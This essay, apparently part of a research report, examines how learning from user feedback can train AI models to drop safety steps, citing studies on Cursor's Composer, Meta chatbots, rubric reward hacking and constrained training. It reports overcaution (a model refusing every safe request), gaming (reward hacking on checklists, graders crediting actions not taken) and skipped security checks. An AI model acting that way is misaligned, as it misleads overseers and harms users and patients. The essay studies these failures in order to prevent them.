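This is true only if "want" covers everything users would care about if they knew the consequences. Cursor can't measure that when it computes the reward, which captures what programmers want given what they know at the time. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security hole may go unnoticed until someone exploits it months later. By then Cursor could have trained and released hundreds of new versions.

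Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Composer can either run a slow security check before each edit or skip it. Out of 1,000 edits, programmers keep 920 when Composer skips the check and 900 when it runs it, because some lose patience waiting and write the code themselves. Five of the 920 unchecked edits contain a security hole that the check would have caught. If nobody finds the holes within the hour, skipping the check gets a higher reward than running it, by 920 to 900.

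Even if Cursor delayed the reward until programmers had found and removed all five holes, skipping the check would still score higher, 915 to 900, because a security hole would count the same as any other deleted edit. The two options would tie only if each hole canceled out four kept edits. A hole that exposes thousands of customers' records is worse than that, so the reward has to reflect how serious the harm is as well as when it appears.

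It also has to include harm to other people, such as the customers whose records leak. If "what users want" means only what the programmer wants, a model could satisfy it perfectly and still leave everyone else worse off.

The best defense of Cursor is that programmers have to keep working with the code they accept, whereas clinicians often hand their patients on to someone else. A programmer who accepts a bad edit in the morning may spend the afternoon repairing it, and one who maintains the same project for years has good reason to be strict. Many coding mistakes are also discovered quickly, because the programmer sees the program crash. This is a good argument for ordinary bugs, and it makes the survival of an edit a better measure than a thumbs-up.

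But people can be strict only about what they notice. In the study of permission prompts, testers let most of the dangerous commands through. Cursor's own example of needless questions also weakens the claim that users will expose a model's tricks. The reward built from users' behavior taught Composer to ask those questions instead of editing code, and Cursor discovered the problem because it was already tracking how often Composer made edits. Cursor does not report tracking how often Composer skips a test or a security check.

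The delay may shrink or grow as agents take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues expect users to return only every few hours or less often, and to give clearer feedback because they will be judging finished work. A programmer with a complete program can test whether it does what they asked. But they will have watched less of the work, so they may find it harder to notice that the agent skipped a check.

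Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer trained on how programmers at a particular organization work. Such a version could learn a bank's strict habits as easily as a rushed startup's loose ones. Unlike a single model trained on everyone, separate versions would at least keep the startup's habits out of the bank's model.

### What Meta found about questions

Neither OpenAI nor Cursor has reported whether user feedback made its model skip safety steps, and no one is known to have measured this among practitioners in a later deployment. The closest evidence comes from Meta, whose researchers studied how learning from the reactions of ordinary chatbot users affects the questions an assistant asks.

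Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which answers from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart emoji, or "love" reaction. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, changing only the weight of this reward and keeping the weights of the helpfulness and safety rewards fixed. This makes the experiment better evidence about cause than the GPT-4o update, which changed several things at once. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

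| | No love reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users gave love reactions to only about 1 message in 1,000, so a 28% increase meant about 1.28 in 1,000. Yet training on this rare signal visibly changed the chatbot's behavior with all users. It became more cheerful and tried to end conversations, because people often send a heart when they say goodbye. Both versions trained on love reactions ended their answers with a question about half as often as the original.

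Many of the lost questions were like "How can I help you further?", which few people would miss, but some had a purpose. When a user reported having a bad day, the original chatbot asked what was on their mind. The reward model gave a higher score to an answer that left out this question and offered reassurance and a list of resources.

The reward model also gave low scores to some correct refusals, since people rarely react with a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such examples, but this barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward. That reward seems to have prevented most of the damage. Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point, which supports the view that signals built for the purpose can largely offset users' preferences. However, the safety reward was trained to recognize harmful answers to hostile prompts,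 and nothing in that training would have led it to protect a useful question.

A later Meta project found one reason clarifying questions can score poorly even if nobody dislikes them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict users' thumbs-up reactions and found that people often gave no reaction to an early clarifying question, then gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed. The prediction models therefore learned to score long answers higher than clarifying questions.

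A clinician could produce the same pattern without being in a hurry. Suppose the assistant asks for the kidney result, the clinician supplies it, and the assistant recommends a suitable dose. The clinician gives the dose a thumbs-up. A reward model that scores each message separately would learn to score doses above questions, even though the assistant got the dose right because it asked.

Nie and colleagues give no figures for the size of this effect, and people chatting with fictional characters have little in common with clinicians. But the finding led them to judge predictions of users' reactions unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They used these predictions only as an extra score when choosing example answers for training. Their main reward came from trained annotators who compared answers.

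Meta's models undervalued questions because users showed approval only when they got the answer. Composer asked too many questions because Cursor's training let it avoid a penalty by asking and did not penalize the questions themselves. In both cases, how the developer assigned credit for a question mattered at least as much as whether users found it annoying.

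## Collecting feedback that reflects outcomes

Assigning credit correctly doesn't help if the people giving feedback never learned whether the answer was good. Developers also have to work out which feedback contains evidence about the result, and where else to find that evidence when the feedback lacks it.

### What makes a verdict informed

A user's feedback is an informed verdict if the user could see the result, gave a clear judgment of it, and bore the consequences. Without the first two conditions, the feedback isn't evidence about the result. The third matters because people who suffer from a bad answer have a reason to count the harm.

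| Reaction | Saw the result? | Clear judgment? | Bore the consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer looks at a chart and asks for the missing label | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A shopper says "thanks for trying" and leaves | Yes | No | Yes |
| A programmer keeps code with a hidden security hole | No | No | Partly, along with customers |
| A clinician gives the immediate dose a thumbs-up | No | Yes | No, the patient does |

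### Small models that trained every night

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a model keeps learning from its own work with nobody checking the results. The study covers 127 simulated runs of up to a year, using small models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks and a simulated user reacted. A judge then chose the attempts worth learning from, and overnight training made the model more likely to repeat them.

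Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that fits a request. The models initially scored about 13 out of 100 on test tasks. The first experiment compared four judges with no training.

| Judge | Basis for its decisions | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | How well the purchase matched the request | 63.2 |
| User's stated verdict | The kind of reaction the user gave, read without error | 41.6 |
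| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| The model itself, hearing the user | The same, plus the user's words | 23.1 |
| No training | – | 14.2 |

The models trained on their own evaluations improved for about a week and then got worse. Over a year, those also trained on user feedback fell to an average of 5, while the model trained on true outcomes finished at 61.

Kongsilp then built a separate judge that was given the user's reaction but not the assistant's work. The first version did fairly well with users who reacted plainly. The second version was given reactions from users who behaved more like real people, some of whom were polite when the assistant failed. One shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the assistant bought nothing. The shopper replied, "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The judge gave this the top score, with 92%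 confidence.

In three of the five runs, the model trained on one to three such replies on the first night. Scores in those runs fell to 0–3 the next day and never recovered, because the models had mostly stopped buying anything. A model that buys nothing produces only failures, so any further mistake by the judge reinforced that behavior.

The third version of the judge first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result. If the user is only thanking the assistant for trying, being sarcastic, settling for less or saying nothing, the judge abstains and the model learns nothing from that attempt. On recorded reactions, this version counted 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second version. But it recognized 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%.

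With this judge, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by runs trained on true outcomes. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from one attempt on the first night in which the assistant politely gave up. By day 60, the four successful runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They learned from about 2 attempts a day, while the runs trained on true outcomes learned from about 20. Having so few lessons may explain the decline, but some runs in an earlier experiment had even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

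The first night gives the clearest evidence that a few bad lessons matter, because every run started at about the same level. Among the 20 shop runs with a separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of them ended at 3 or below. Only one of the other thirteen ended below 28, and that run never learned anything.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a large commercial model, because three polite replies could hardly ruin one. The small models mostly learned to complete a purchase. Kongsilp also wrote the shop's users, and the third judge's training guide contained an example almost identical to the loafers reply, so the judge's success with those users was not an independent test.

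### When customers thank the assistant for failing

The last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose simulated customers can see the conversation but not the company's database. One customer asked the assistant to cancel all their upcoming flights. The assistant failed to complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed.

The judge classified this reaction correctly, because the customer was satisfied. But in 80% of the attempts it accepted as lessons, the assistant had failed and the customer had thanked it. Over 30 days of training on reactions, the larger model's success rate on test tasks fell from 23% to 4%. It also fell in runs trained on true outcomes, to 13%, perhaps because most of their lessons came from airline tasks. The difference was much clearer on airline tasks, where the success rate was 35% after training on outcomes and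 2% after training on reactions.

A better reader of reactions could not have fixed this. Suppose a clinician thanks the assistant 90% of the time when a dose will turn out to be harmless. If a harmful dose looks the same when the clinician reads the answer, they will thank the assistant 90% of the time for that too. The odds of harm are 1 to 499 before the thanks, and afterward they are

(1 × 0.9) / (499 × 0.9) = 1/499.

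The thanks cancels out. A perfect reader would know exactly how pleased the clinician was and still know nothing new about the patient.

Cleaning up the ratings has the same limit. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that estimates how reliable each rater is and infers the most likely correct label. But if none of the clinicians has seen a patient's kidney result, they may all give the same rating, which would leave no disagreement for the method to correct.

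Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only when they could check the result, and otherwise adding signals that someone can verify.

### Asking again later

The simplest way to collect feedback that reflects outcomes is to delay the rating. The developer stores the answer, waits until its consequences should be known, shows the user what happened and asks for a second rating. The developer then trains the model on the second rating instead of the first.

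Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *RLHS* how much this can change people's opinions. They recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after the outcome was known. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and had to ask the chatbot about the products. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding what, if anything, to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

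| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings were nearly the same, although one was giving much worse advice. Ratings of Claude had similarly fallen below average among users who seemed to have acted against their own values on its advice.

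But the experimenters told these shoppers the truth immediately. A clinician would have to hear about the injury, connect it with the dose and then give feedback. Staff in the Brussels hospital rated fewer than 1% of answers even when they had just received them.

Delayed ratings also work badly for rare harms. Suppose 500 clinicians skip the kidney test, one patient is injured as a result, and all the clinicians report honestly a month later. 499 of them will say that everything went well. By the earlier figures, skipping the test saves 1,000 minutes in total, but the injury is as bad as losing 5,000, so skipping does five times as much harm as good despite the nearly unanimous positive ratings.

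### Rating simulated consequences

A developer can avoid the wait by simulating what happens next. Liang and colleagues propose a method in which a person, or a model playing the user, talks to the assistant and makes a decision. A world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, then generates an outcome. An evaluator rates the assistant after seeing that outcome, and the assistant learns from the rating.

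The assistant's sales talk does not affect the world model's simulation. An assistant that falsely promises 8K resolution may persuade the shopper to buy, but the simulated television will be no sharper, so exaggeration is no longer rewarded.

In the training experiments, language models simulated the shoppers, the evaluators and the world. An assistant trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the real value of its advice to shoppers was −0.71. When training used simulated outcomes instead, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the value rose to 0.18. The value was still 0.12 when the assistant's own, much smaller model simulated the outcomes, so the simulation didn't need to be very accurate.

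The world model must be more accurate when harms are rare. If it generates one outcome for each kidney patient, the evaluator will see no injury 499 times in 500. The developer could instead show the evaluator an estimated probability of injury, but the estimate would have to be good. With a harm worth 5,000 minutes, the two-minute test is worthwhile as long as the risk is above 1 in 2,500. If the model estimated the risk at 1 in 5,000, even a careful evaluator would prefer the immediate dose.

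Estimating such small probabilities accurately is hard. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict what happens when a robot arm pushes a cube past an object it shouldn't touch. On new layouts, the model's estimates of the chance of an accident were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points. That error was small enough for the robot task, but it is 12 times the 0.2% risk in the kidney example.

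The researchers then continued the training with comparisons, in which a truthful judge picked whichever of two possible outcomes was closer to what had happened. This shifted 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that did not occur in any of the 80 simulated variations of a situation. An outcome that never happens can still win many comparisons by being nearly right. The altered model overestimated the danger and refused safe pushes, so an assistant that relied on a similar model might ask too many questions.

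The damage was avoidable, since training on actual outcomes caused almost no such shift, and most of the harm to the robot's decisions disappeared when Shi and colleagues excluded physically impossible events. A developer who uses simulated consequences should therefore check the simulator's probabilities against real frequencies, which still requires collecting real outcomes. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect, such as those that often occur during a hospital stay.

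### Tracing incidents and reverted code

Software companies already link some decisions to real outcomes by recording each change and tracing any failure back to the change that caused it. An assistant's developer could do the same with answers, as long as the developer also records which safety steps each answer left out.

Amazon's Prime Video requires engineers to write a report after an incident and identify the code responsible. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) used reports on 377 incidents that engineers attributed to a code change to identify 149 risky changes with high confidence. They trained a model to recognize similar changes so that a person could review them before release. In tests, the model found 79% of the risky changes, and 93% of the changes it flagged were risky.

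In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) used past incidents at Meta to decide which changes to hold back during sensitive periods. By stopping the riskiest 5% of changes, the company's existing model would have caught 18.7% of severe incidents, and a language model trained on earlier incidents would have caught about 26%. The existing model had to stop half of all changes to catch 85% of severe incidents, so a company with good records of what went wrong still has to choose between safety and delay.

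Where nobody writes incident reports, a developer can look for reverts, in which programmers undo an earlier change. *ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) searched 22 large projects for commit messages that mentioned a revert and named the earlier change. GPT-4o read the evidence for each case three times, and a case was kept only if the model identified a defect every time. This removed about half of the 6,257 candidates, mostly because the programmers hadn't explained the revert clearly. The method gives fairly trustworthy examples of bad code, but it misses most bad code because reverts made up only about 13% of the projects' fixes.

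Programmers don't undo every change that causes harm. Researchers at Google followed 3.52 million code changes for *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). Programmers reverted AI-generated C++ about 10% less often than human-written code. But reviewers raised almost twice as many objections that had to be settled before release, and over a year the computing cost of mostly AI-written functions grew about 5% more. The comparison can't prove that AI caused these problems, since programmers may use it for different work. But a reward based on reverts alone would have rated the AI-generated code as better despite them.

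Delay also creates wrong labels. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) cites research in which programmers took between one day and more than 11 years to discover defects, with medians typically near or below 90 days. Developers of defect predictors often wait 90 days and then label a change sound if nobody has complained. Where the median is close to 90 days, about half of the defective changes would be labeled sound. *IRJIT* (2022) describes correcting the label when a defect appears later. But Cursor could complete about 430 training cycles in 90 days, and correcting a label doesn't undo what the model has already learned from it.

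It can also be hard to tell whether the assistant was responsible. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) notes that programmers often mix their own code with AI-generated code and don't always say which is which. For *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), researchers searched public projects for messages in which programmers blamed an AI tool for a problem they had fixed. They found 914 candidates and had to inspect them by hand. The search could find only faults that someone had noticed, fixed and blamed on AI in writing. Attribution would be even harder in hospitals, because a frail patient's seizure has many possible causes.

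### The price of waiting

Waiting for outcomes also means letting some harm happen. By the earlier calculation, a developer needs about 1,500 unchecked patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one injury, and should expect three injuries among them. A clinician who prescribes the drug ten times a week would need almost three years to see that many patients. Skipping their tests saves clinicians 50 hours, but three injuries, counted as 5,000 minutes each, amount to a loss of 250 hours.

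A single injury wouldn't show that skipping the test caused harm, because patients can develop the same symptoms for other reasons. Suppose 1 patient in 500 would have those symptoms even with the test, and skipping it raises this to 2 in 500. To detect the difference, the developer would have to compare two large groups of patients, one that had the test and one that didn't.

| What the developer wants | Patients without the test | Expected injuries from skipping it |
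|---|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing at least one injury | 1,500 | 3 |
| The same, if staff trace only one injury in four | 6,000 | 12 |
| An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 500 | 11,700, plus as many with the test | 23 |

The last row uses the standard formula for comparing two proportions at the 5% significance level. Even the Penda trial enrolled fewer patients than this.

A developer can learn faster from an earlier sign of trouble, such as how often a kidney test would have changed the dose. In the earlier example, where one patient in ten had weak kidneys, some patients who received the immediate dose will have a kidney test soon afterward for another reason. If these patients are typical, reviewing 29 of their records would give a 95% chance of finding at least one who needed a different dose (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). Staff might also find the mistake in time to correct it. The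 developer would still need medical research to learn how often a wrong dose causes an injury.

### Sending disputed cases to experts

Experts who aren't busy treating patients can judge an answer without hurrying, but there are too few of them to read every answer. So developers look for the cases where an expert's opinion is most likely to change the label.

*RLTHF* (2025) describes a procedure in which a language model labels which of two answers is better, and a reward model trained on those labels identifies the ones that fit the general pattern poorly. The system reverses labels that strongly contradict the pattern and sends the uncertain ones to people. This saves effort when the pattern is right. But if a developer applied it to hurried clinicians' votes, it could reverse the rare vote for the kidney question, which the developer would want to keep, because that vote would look like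 a mistake.

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a method that uses disagreement between several models to choose which cases experts see. The experts' decisions go into a written codebook, which guides the labeling of other cases, so one decision could cover thousands of answers. For example, experts might decide that an assistant should ask for a recent kidney result before suggesting a dose of any drug the kidneys clear, unless the record already contains one.

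Experts need good tools as well as time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares several ways of labeling preferences against labels that people had verified. In its two sets of results, people working without AI tools matched the verified labels 81% and 76% of the time. Language models guided by human labels and relevant examples reached 93% and 84%, while unguided models reached 75% and 63%. The paper also reports pairs of answers that people outside the field couldn't easily judge. A project that sends disputed medical answers to general annotators may therefore get labels from people who have enough time but not enough medical knowledge.

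If experts review only disputed answers, they will miss errors that nobody disputes. For example, if every clinician likes an answer that gives a dose immediately and every model rates it correct, no expert will see it. Developers should also send experts a random sample of answers that everyone liked, especially in fields where a mistake could cause serious harm.

Experts can also err by asking for too much. A reviewer with an hour to spare may want every possible check, as guideline writers did when they created 27 hours of recommended work a day. Reviewers should see how long each check takes and what else the practitioner could do with that time. They should also see the patient's outcome when there is one, because an expert who reads only the conversation has to predict it.

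### Removing allergy alerts with evidence from patients

Better evidence can also justify removing a safety step. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* examined all 101,492 drug allergy alerts that prescribers received at a large Alabama hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, so a system that learned from those overrides would hide nearly all the alerts.

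The overrides showed almost nothing about which alerts mattered, because prescribers dismissed 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. The reasons they entered were not much help either. The most common was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", but physicians told the researchers that they often expected a false alarm and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default.

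The researchers looked at the patients' records instead. In 70% of alerts, the patient had received the same drug before. In 52% of all alerts, the patient had received it after the allergy went into the record, which suggests they could tolerate it. Only 9.7% of alerts concerned the exact drug listed as the allergy, while the rest concerned related drugs. Hiding the alerts in the 52% group would remove about 52,800 alerts and leave 48,700, regardless of how often prescribers dismissed them.

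Prescribers overrode alerts at nearly the same rate whether the patient had received the drug before (98.9%) or not (98.8%), so these groups could be told apart using the medication records but not the prescribers' clicks.

The hospital shouldn't hide those alerts yet, because the study assumed without confirming that patients had tolerated the earlier doses. An earlier dose may show only that someone dismissed an earlier alert. The researchers suggest searching clinical notes for reactions and checking whether the patient needed an antihistamine, a drug that treats allergic symptoms. They warn that some drugs, such as the antibiotic vancomycin, can cause a reaction in someone who tolerated them before, and that a patient's condition can change. For uncertain cases, they propose replacing the pop-up with a quiet note about the patient's history.

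## Limiting what user feedback may change

Practitioners can see immediately whether an answer is too long, too stiff or badly laid out, but they seldom see the rare harm that a safety step prevents. A developer can therefore let practitioners' feedback shape tone, length and format, but change a safety step only after a separate decision based on evidence about harm. The developer, or the hospital that uses the assistant, would keep a list of protected steps, such as the kidney question.

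Training an assistant to give shorter answers can remove safety questions, because questions add length. Feedback can also change an assistant without training, so the protection has to cover system prompts, stored memory and the choice between versions in an A/B test as well as the model's weights. Under this protection, for example, a clinician's saved preference could shorten the kidney question but not remove it.

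### Setting a minimum rate

When training combines user approval and safety using fixed weights, approval can outweigh safety. Han and colleagues at Meta, whose chatbot learned to say goodbye too often, suggested optimizing for love reactions only when an answer also scored high on helpfulness. Constrained training applies a similar idea to behavior: the developer sets how often the assistant must perform a step, then optimizes for user approval within that limit.

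Let *q* be the share of cases needing the kidney question in which the assistant asks it. Training then maximizes

average user reward − τ × KL, subject to *q* ≥ 0.90

To enforce the limit, the training system adds a term with a multiplier, λ, and maximizes

average user reward − τ × KL + λ × (*q* − 0.90)

The multiplier acts as a safety reward of adjustable size. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses the same form for several user preferences and several protected goals at once, and gives an exact formula for the best model at any fixed multiplier. In the kidney example, where the assistant starts at 90%, the users' gap is 0.49 and τ is 0.25, the formula becomes

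*q* / (1 − *q*) = 9 × exp((λ − 0.49) / 0.25)

When the multiplier λ is 0.49, the exponent is zero, the odds stay at 9 to 1 and the assistant keeps asking 90% of the time. The multiplier has to equal the gap only because the assistant started at the required rate. A minimum of 80% would need a multiplier of 0.29, 95% would need 0.68 and 99% would need 1.09.

The developer doesn't have to work out these values. After each round, the system measures how often the assistant asks and adds the shortfall to λ, or subtracts any excess, without letting λ fall below zero. If the system retrained the assistant fully each time, the first five rounds would go as follows.

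| Round | Multiplier | Assistant asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 83% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 87% |
| 4 | 0.44 | 88% |
| 5 | 0.46 | 89% |

If clinicians later became busier and the gap grew to 0.80, the rate would fall to 72% with a fixed safety reward of 0.49. The multiplier would instead rise to 0.80 and bring the rate back to 90%.

### What constrained training has achieved

The best-known early version is Safe RLHF, from 2023. It learns separate scores for helpfulness and harm, then maximizes the helpfulness score while capping the average harm score (*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, 2026). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model will stay within the cap, and proposes a method that offers a statistical guarantee.

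A more recent experiment tested a trade-off between brevity and accuracy that hurried feedback might also create. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve school math problems as briefly as possible, subject to minimum rates for correct answers and proper formatting. Their largest model averaged 257 tokens per answer and got 88.7% right. A method that pursued the same goals without minimum rates cut the average to 127 tokens, but only 76.8% of its answers were right. The minimum rates kept the model from sacrificing accuracy for brevity, although a computer can check a math answer far more easily than it can tell whether a kidney question was needed.

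Training can also fail to reach a required minimum. In a driving simulation, Girgis and colleagues required the car to stay on drivable ground in 99% of scenes. Training raised the rate on real scenes from 78.9% to 92.8%, which was still below the requirement.

Limits on a behavior depend on how accurately the system measures it. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a small model that reads images and text, capping harmful help and refusals of legitimate requests at 10% each. The software that scored the responses reported refusals in 18% of harmless cases when the true figure was 2%. The system therefore kept pushing the model to refuse less, which worked against the cap on harm. The model gave harmful help on 7.6% of test prompts, barely better than the 8.9% after ordinary training. After Han corrected the scores using a few hundred labeled responses, the figure fell to 4.8%.

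The same kind of error could affect the kidney question. If the software overstated how often the assistant asked it by ten percentage points, the multiplier would stop rising when the true rate reached 80%.

Han also found that a common training method can cancel the multiplier. The method divides each group of scores by their spread, as Tan and colleagues did, so a larger penalty does not change the training. With that method, the caps did not reduce harm. In the kidney example, every safety reward above 0.49 would give the same push toward asking.

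*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that its limit holds across answers as a whole, not for each one, so a developer should measure the rate separately for hurried requests.

### Rewards based on written rules

A developer can also write down what a good answer must do and have a model check each requirement. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) broke the company's policy into simple statements, such as that a response contains judgmental language. A language model estimated how likely each statement was to be true, and the researchers added the result to a helpfulness reward. They compared this method with training on people's safety ratings.

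| Training | Avoided unsafe content | Answered safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With people's safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The ratings made the model safest but also far too cautious. In an earlier attempt, the model refused every safe request in the test and earned a perfect safety score. Mu and colleagues traced this to having too few ratings in which people marked down needless refusals.

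Rules have weaknesses too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used checklists to train a model on medical questions. Three leading models then compared its answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the checklist, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers covered more material, but they were less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer.

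A rule that rewards any mention of kidneys could therefore produce a full standard dose followed by "consider renal function." A better rule would reward the assistant for withholding the dose until it has a kidney function result, and penalize it for asking when the record already contains one. The grader must then check both parts. The most common of the grading mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed was giving full credit to an answer that met only one of two requirements.

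### A release test for omissions

A developer can test whether an update has made the assistant drop a safety step by using cases that differ only in whether the step is worth doing.

| Version of the case | What the assistant should do | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| The record has no recent kidney result | Ask for one before giving a dose | Missed step |
| The record has this morning's result | Use it and give the dose | Needless step |
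| The kidneys do not clear the drug | Give the dose | Needless step |

The developer needs to count both missed steps and unnecessary questions, because an assistant can eliminate either one by always asking or never asking. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) similarly scores medical advice on both harm and "overburden", which includes sending patients for care they don't need. Physicians kept both rates low, but several models did not, and superficial changes in how a patient presented often made the models do worse.

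Each case should therefore have a calm version and a hurried one. If the record has no kidney result, a user saying "just give me the dose" should not change what the assistant does.

Such a test takes a lot of expert work. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) built 1,000 variants of 100 clinical cases and collected 12,747 judgments from 29 physicians about which actions would help or harm. A developer checking a few dozen protected steps could write far fewer cases for each and run them on the old and new versions of its assistant.

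Where the assistant can act, its activity log is better evidence of what it did than another model's opinion. In *HealthCraft*, Dent (2026) tested models in a simulated emergency department where they could search records and place orders. Dent compared an AI grader's verdicts on 44 criteria with the log. They disagreed 63 times, and in 73% of those cases the grader had credited the model with actions that were not in the log. A log could similarly confirm that the assistant opened the right patient's kidney result.

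The developer should also keep these cases out of training. In a small pilot, models passed 92.9% of the criteria that gave credit for restraint, and Dent warns that a model could exploit such criteria if developers used them as a training reward. For example, an assistant could meet a criterion against placing dangerous orders by doing nothing.

### How an average hides a missing step

Suppose the release test covers 200 safety steps, and an update cuts how often the assistant asks about kidneys from 90% to 5%. That drop alone lowers the average across all steps by only 0.4 percentage points. If the other 199 steps improve by half a point each, the average rises, and the update looks slightly safer than the version it replaces.

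Models' safety varies widely from case to case. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from what a model leaves out, from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several scenarios but 4 in one about reducing the harm from a risky behavior. In Dent's test, models often met 10 of a task's 11 criteria but failed the one critical for safety. Dent gives such attempts a score of zero. Claude Opus 4.6 missed at least one critical item in 27.5% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 34.0%, though newer models have since replaced both.

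A developer could use the same all-or-nothing rule as a training reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) argues that in a weighted sum, an answer's other merits can offset its failure to meet an essential requirement, so its method withholds the reward when an answer clearly fails one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups related criteria so that a model gets little reward for meeting only the easy ones.

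However, strict gates can make learning harder. When Girgis and colleagues gave their driving model a score of zero for breaking any major rule, its overall score on real scenes fell from 0.651 before training to 0.612. With adjustable multipliers instead, it rose to 0.774. They think the model can't learn from partial improvement when every violation scores zero. Gradual penalties therefore make sense in training, with strict limits for each step at release.

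The limits have to allow for chance. In 100 cases that need the kidney question, an assistant whose true rate of asking is 90% has about a 2% chance of asking in fewer than 84. If its true rate drops to 75%, that chance rises to about 98%. A developer that blocked any update scoring below 84 would therefore catch nearly every drop of that size. With 200 protected steps, this rule would also produce about four false alarms per release, so the developer should retest the flagged steps with new cases before delaying the launch.

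### Treating feedback as a report

Complaints are still useful when they aren't used in a reward. A developer can treat each one as a report that something may be wrong, find the cause and then decide what to change.

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how Canvas Medical handled feedback on Hyperscribe, an agent that listens to medical visits and updates patients' charts. The company collected 107 pieces of feedback over three months. In one, a clinician complained that the agent had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. A thumbs-down would not have revealed the causes, but staff found that the agent's instructions for telling speakers apart were vague, so they rewrote them and switched to better speech recognition software.

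Many complaints did not call for a change to the agent. The study lists 19 investigation outcomes, of which only six were product improvements. Seven involved teaching customers how to use the product, four were requests for customization and two were requests for new features. If Canvas had trained the agent on every complaint, it would have tried to fix problems that were not in the model.

Before releasing changes, the company tested them on 823 cases using scoring criteria that 20 clinicians had written. Error reports fell from 79% of feedback to 30%, and positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. The comments were few and voluntary, so these shares could have shifted because different people chose to write in. On the test cases, the median score rose from 84% to 95%, but almost all of that increase came when the company adopted newer underlying models. Three earlier rounds of changes to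 instructions and software had made no visible difference. The project is good evidence that a company can investigate feedback and test its response, but weaker evidence that doing so caused the improvement. It also dealt with chart quality and did not measure skipped safety steps.

The process was expensive in clinicians' time, at 919 hours, although most of its products are reusable. Computing cost about $25,000.

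Hospitals can investigate dismissed alerts in the same way. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a procedure at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system. Staff ranked about 1,500 alerts by how often people overrode them and found that 11 produced nearly half of all overrides. They showed the worst ones to a panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical experts, then interviewed users about one alert the panel couldn't explain.

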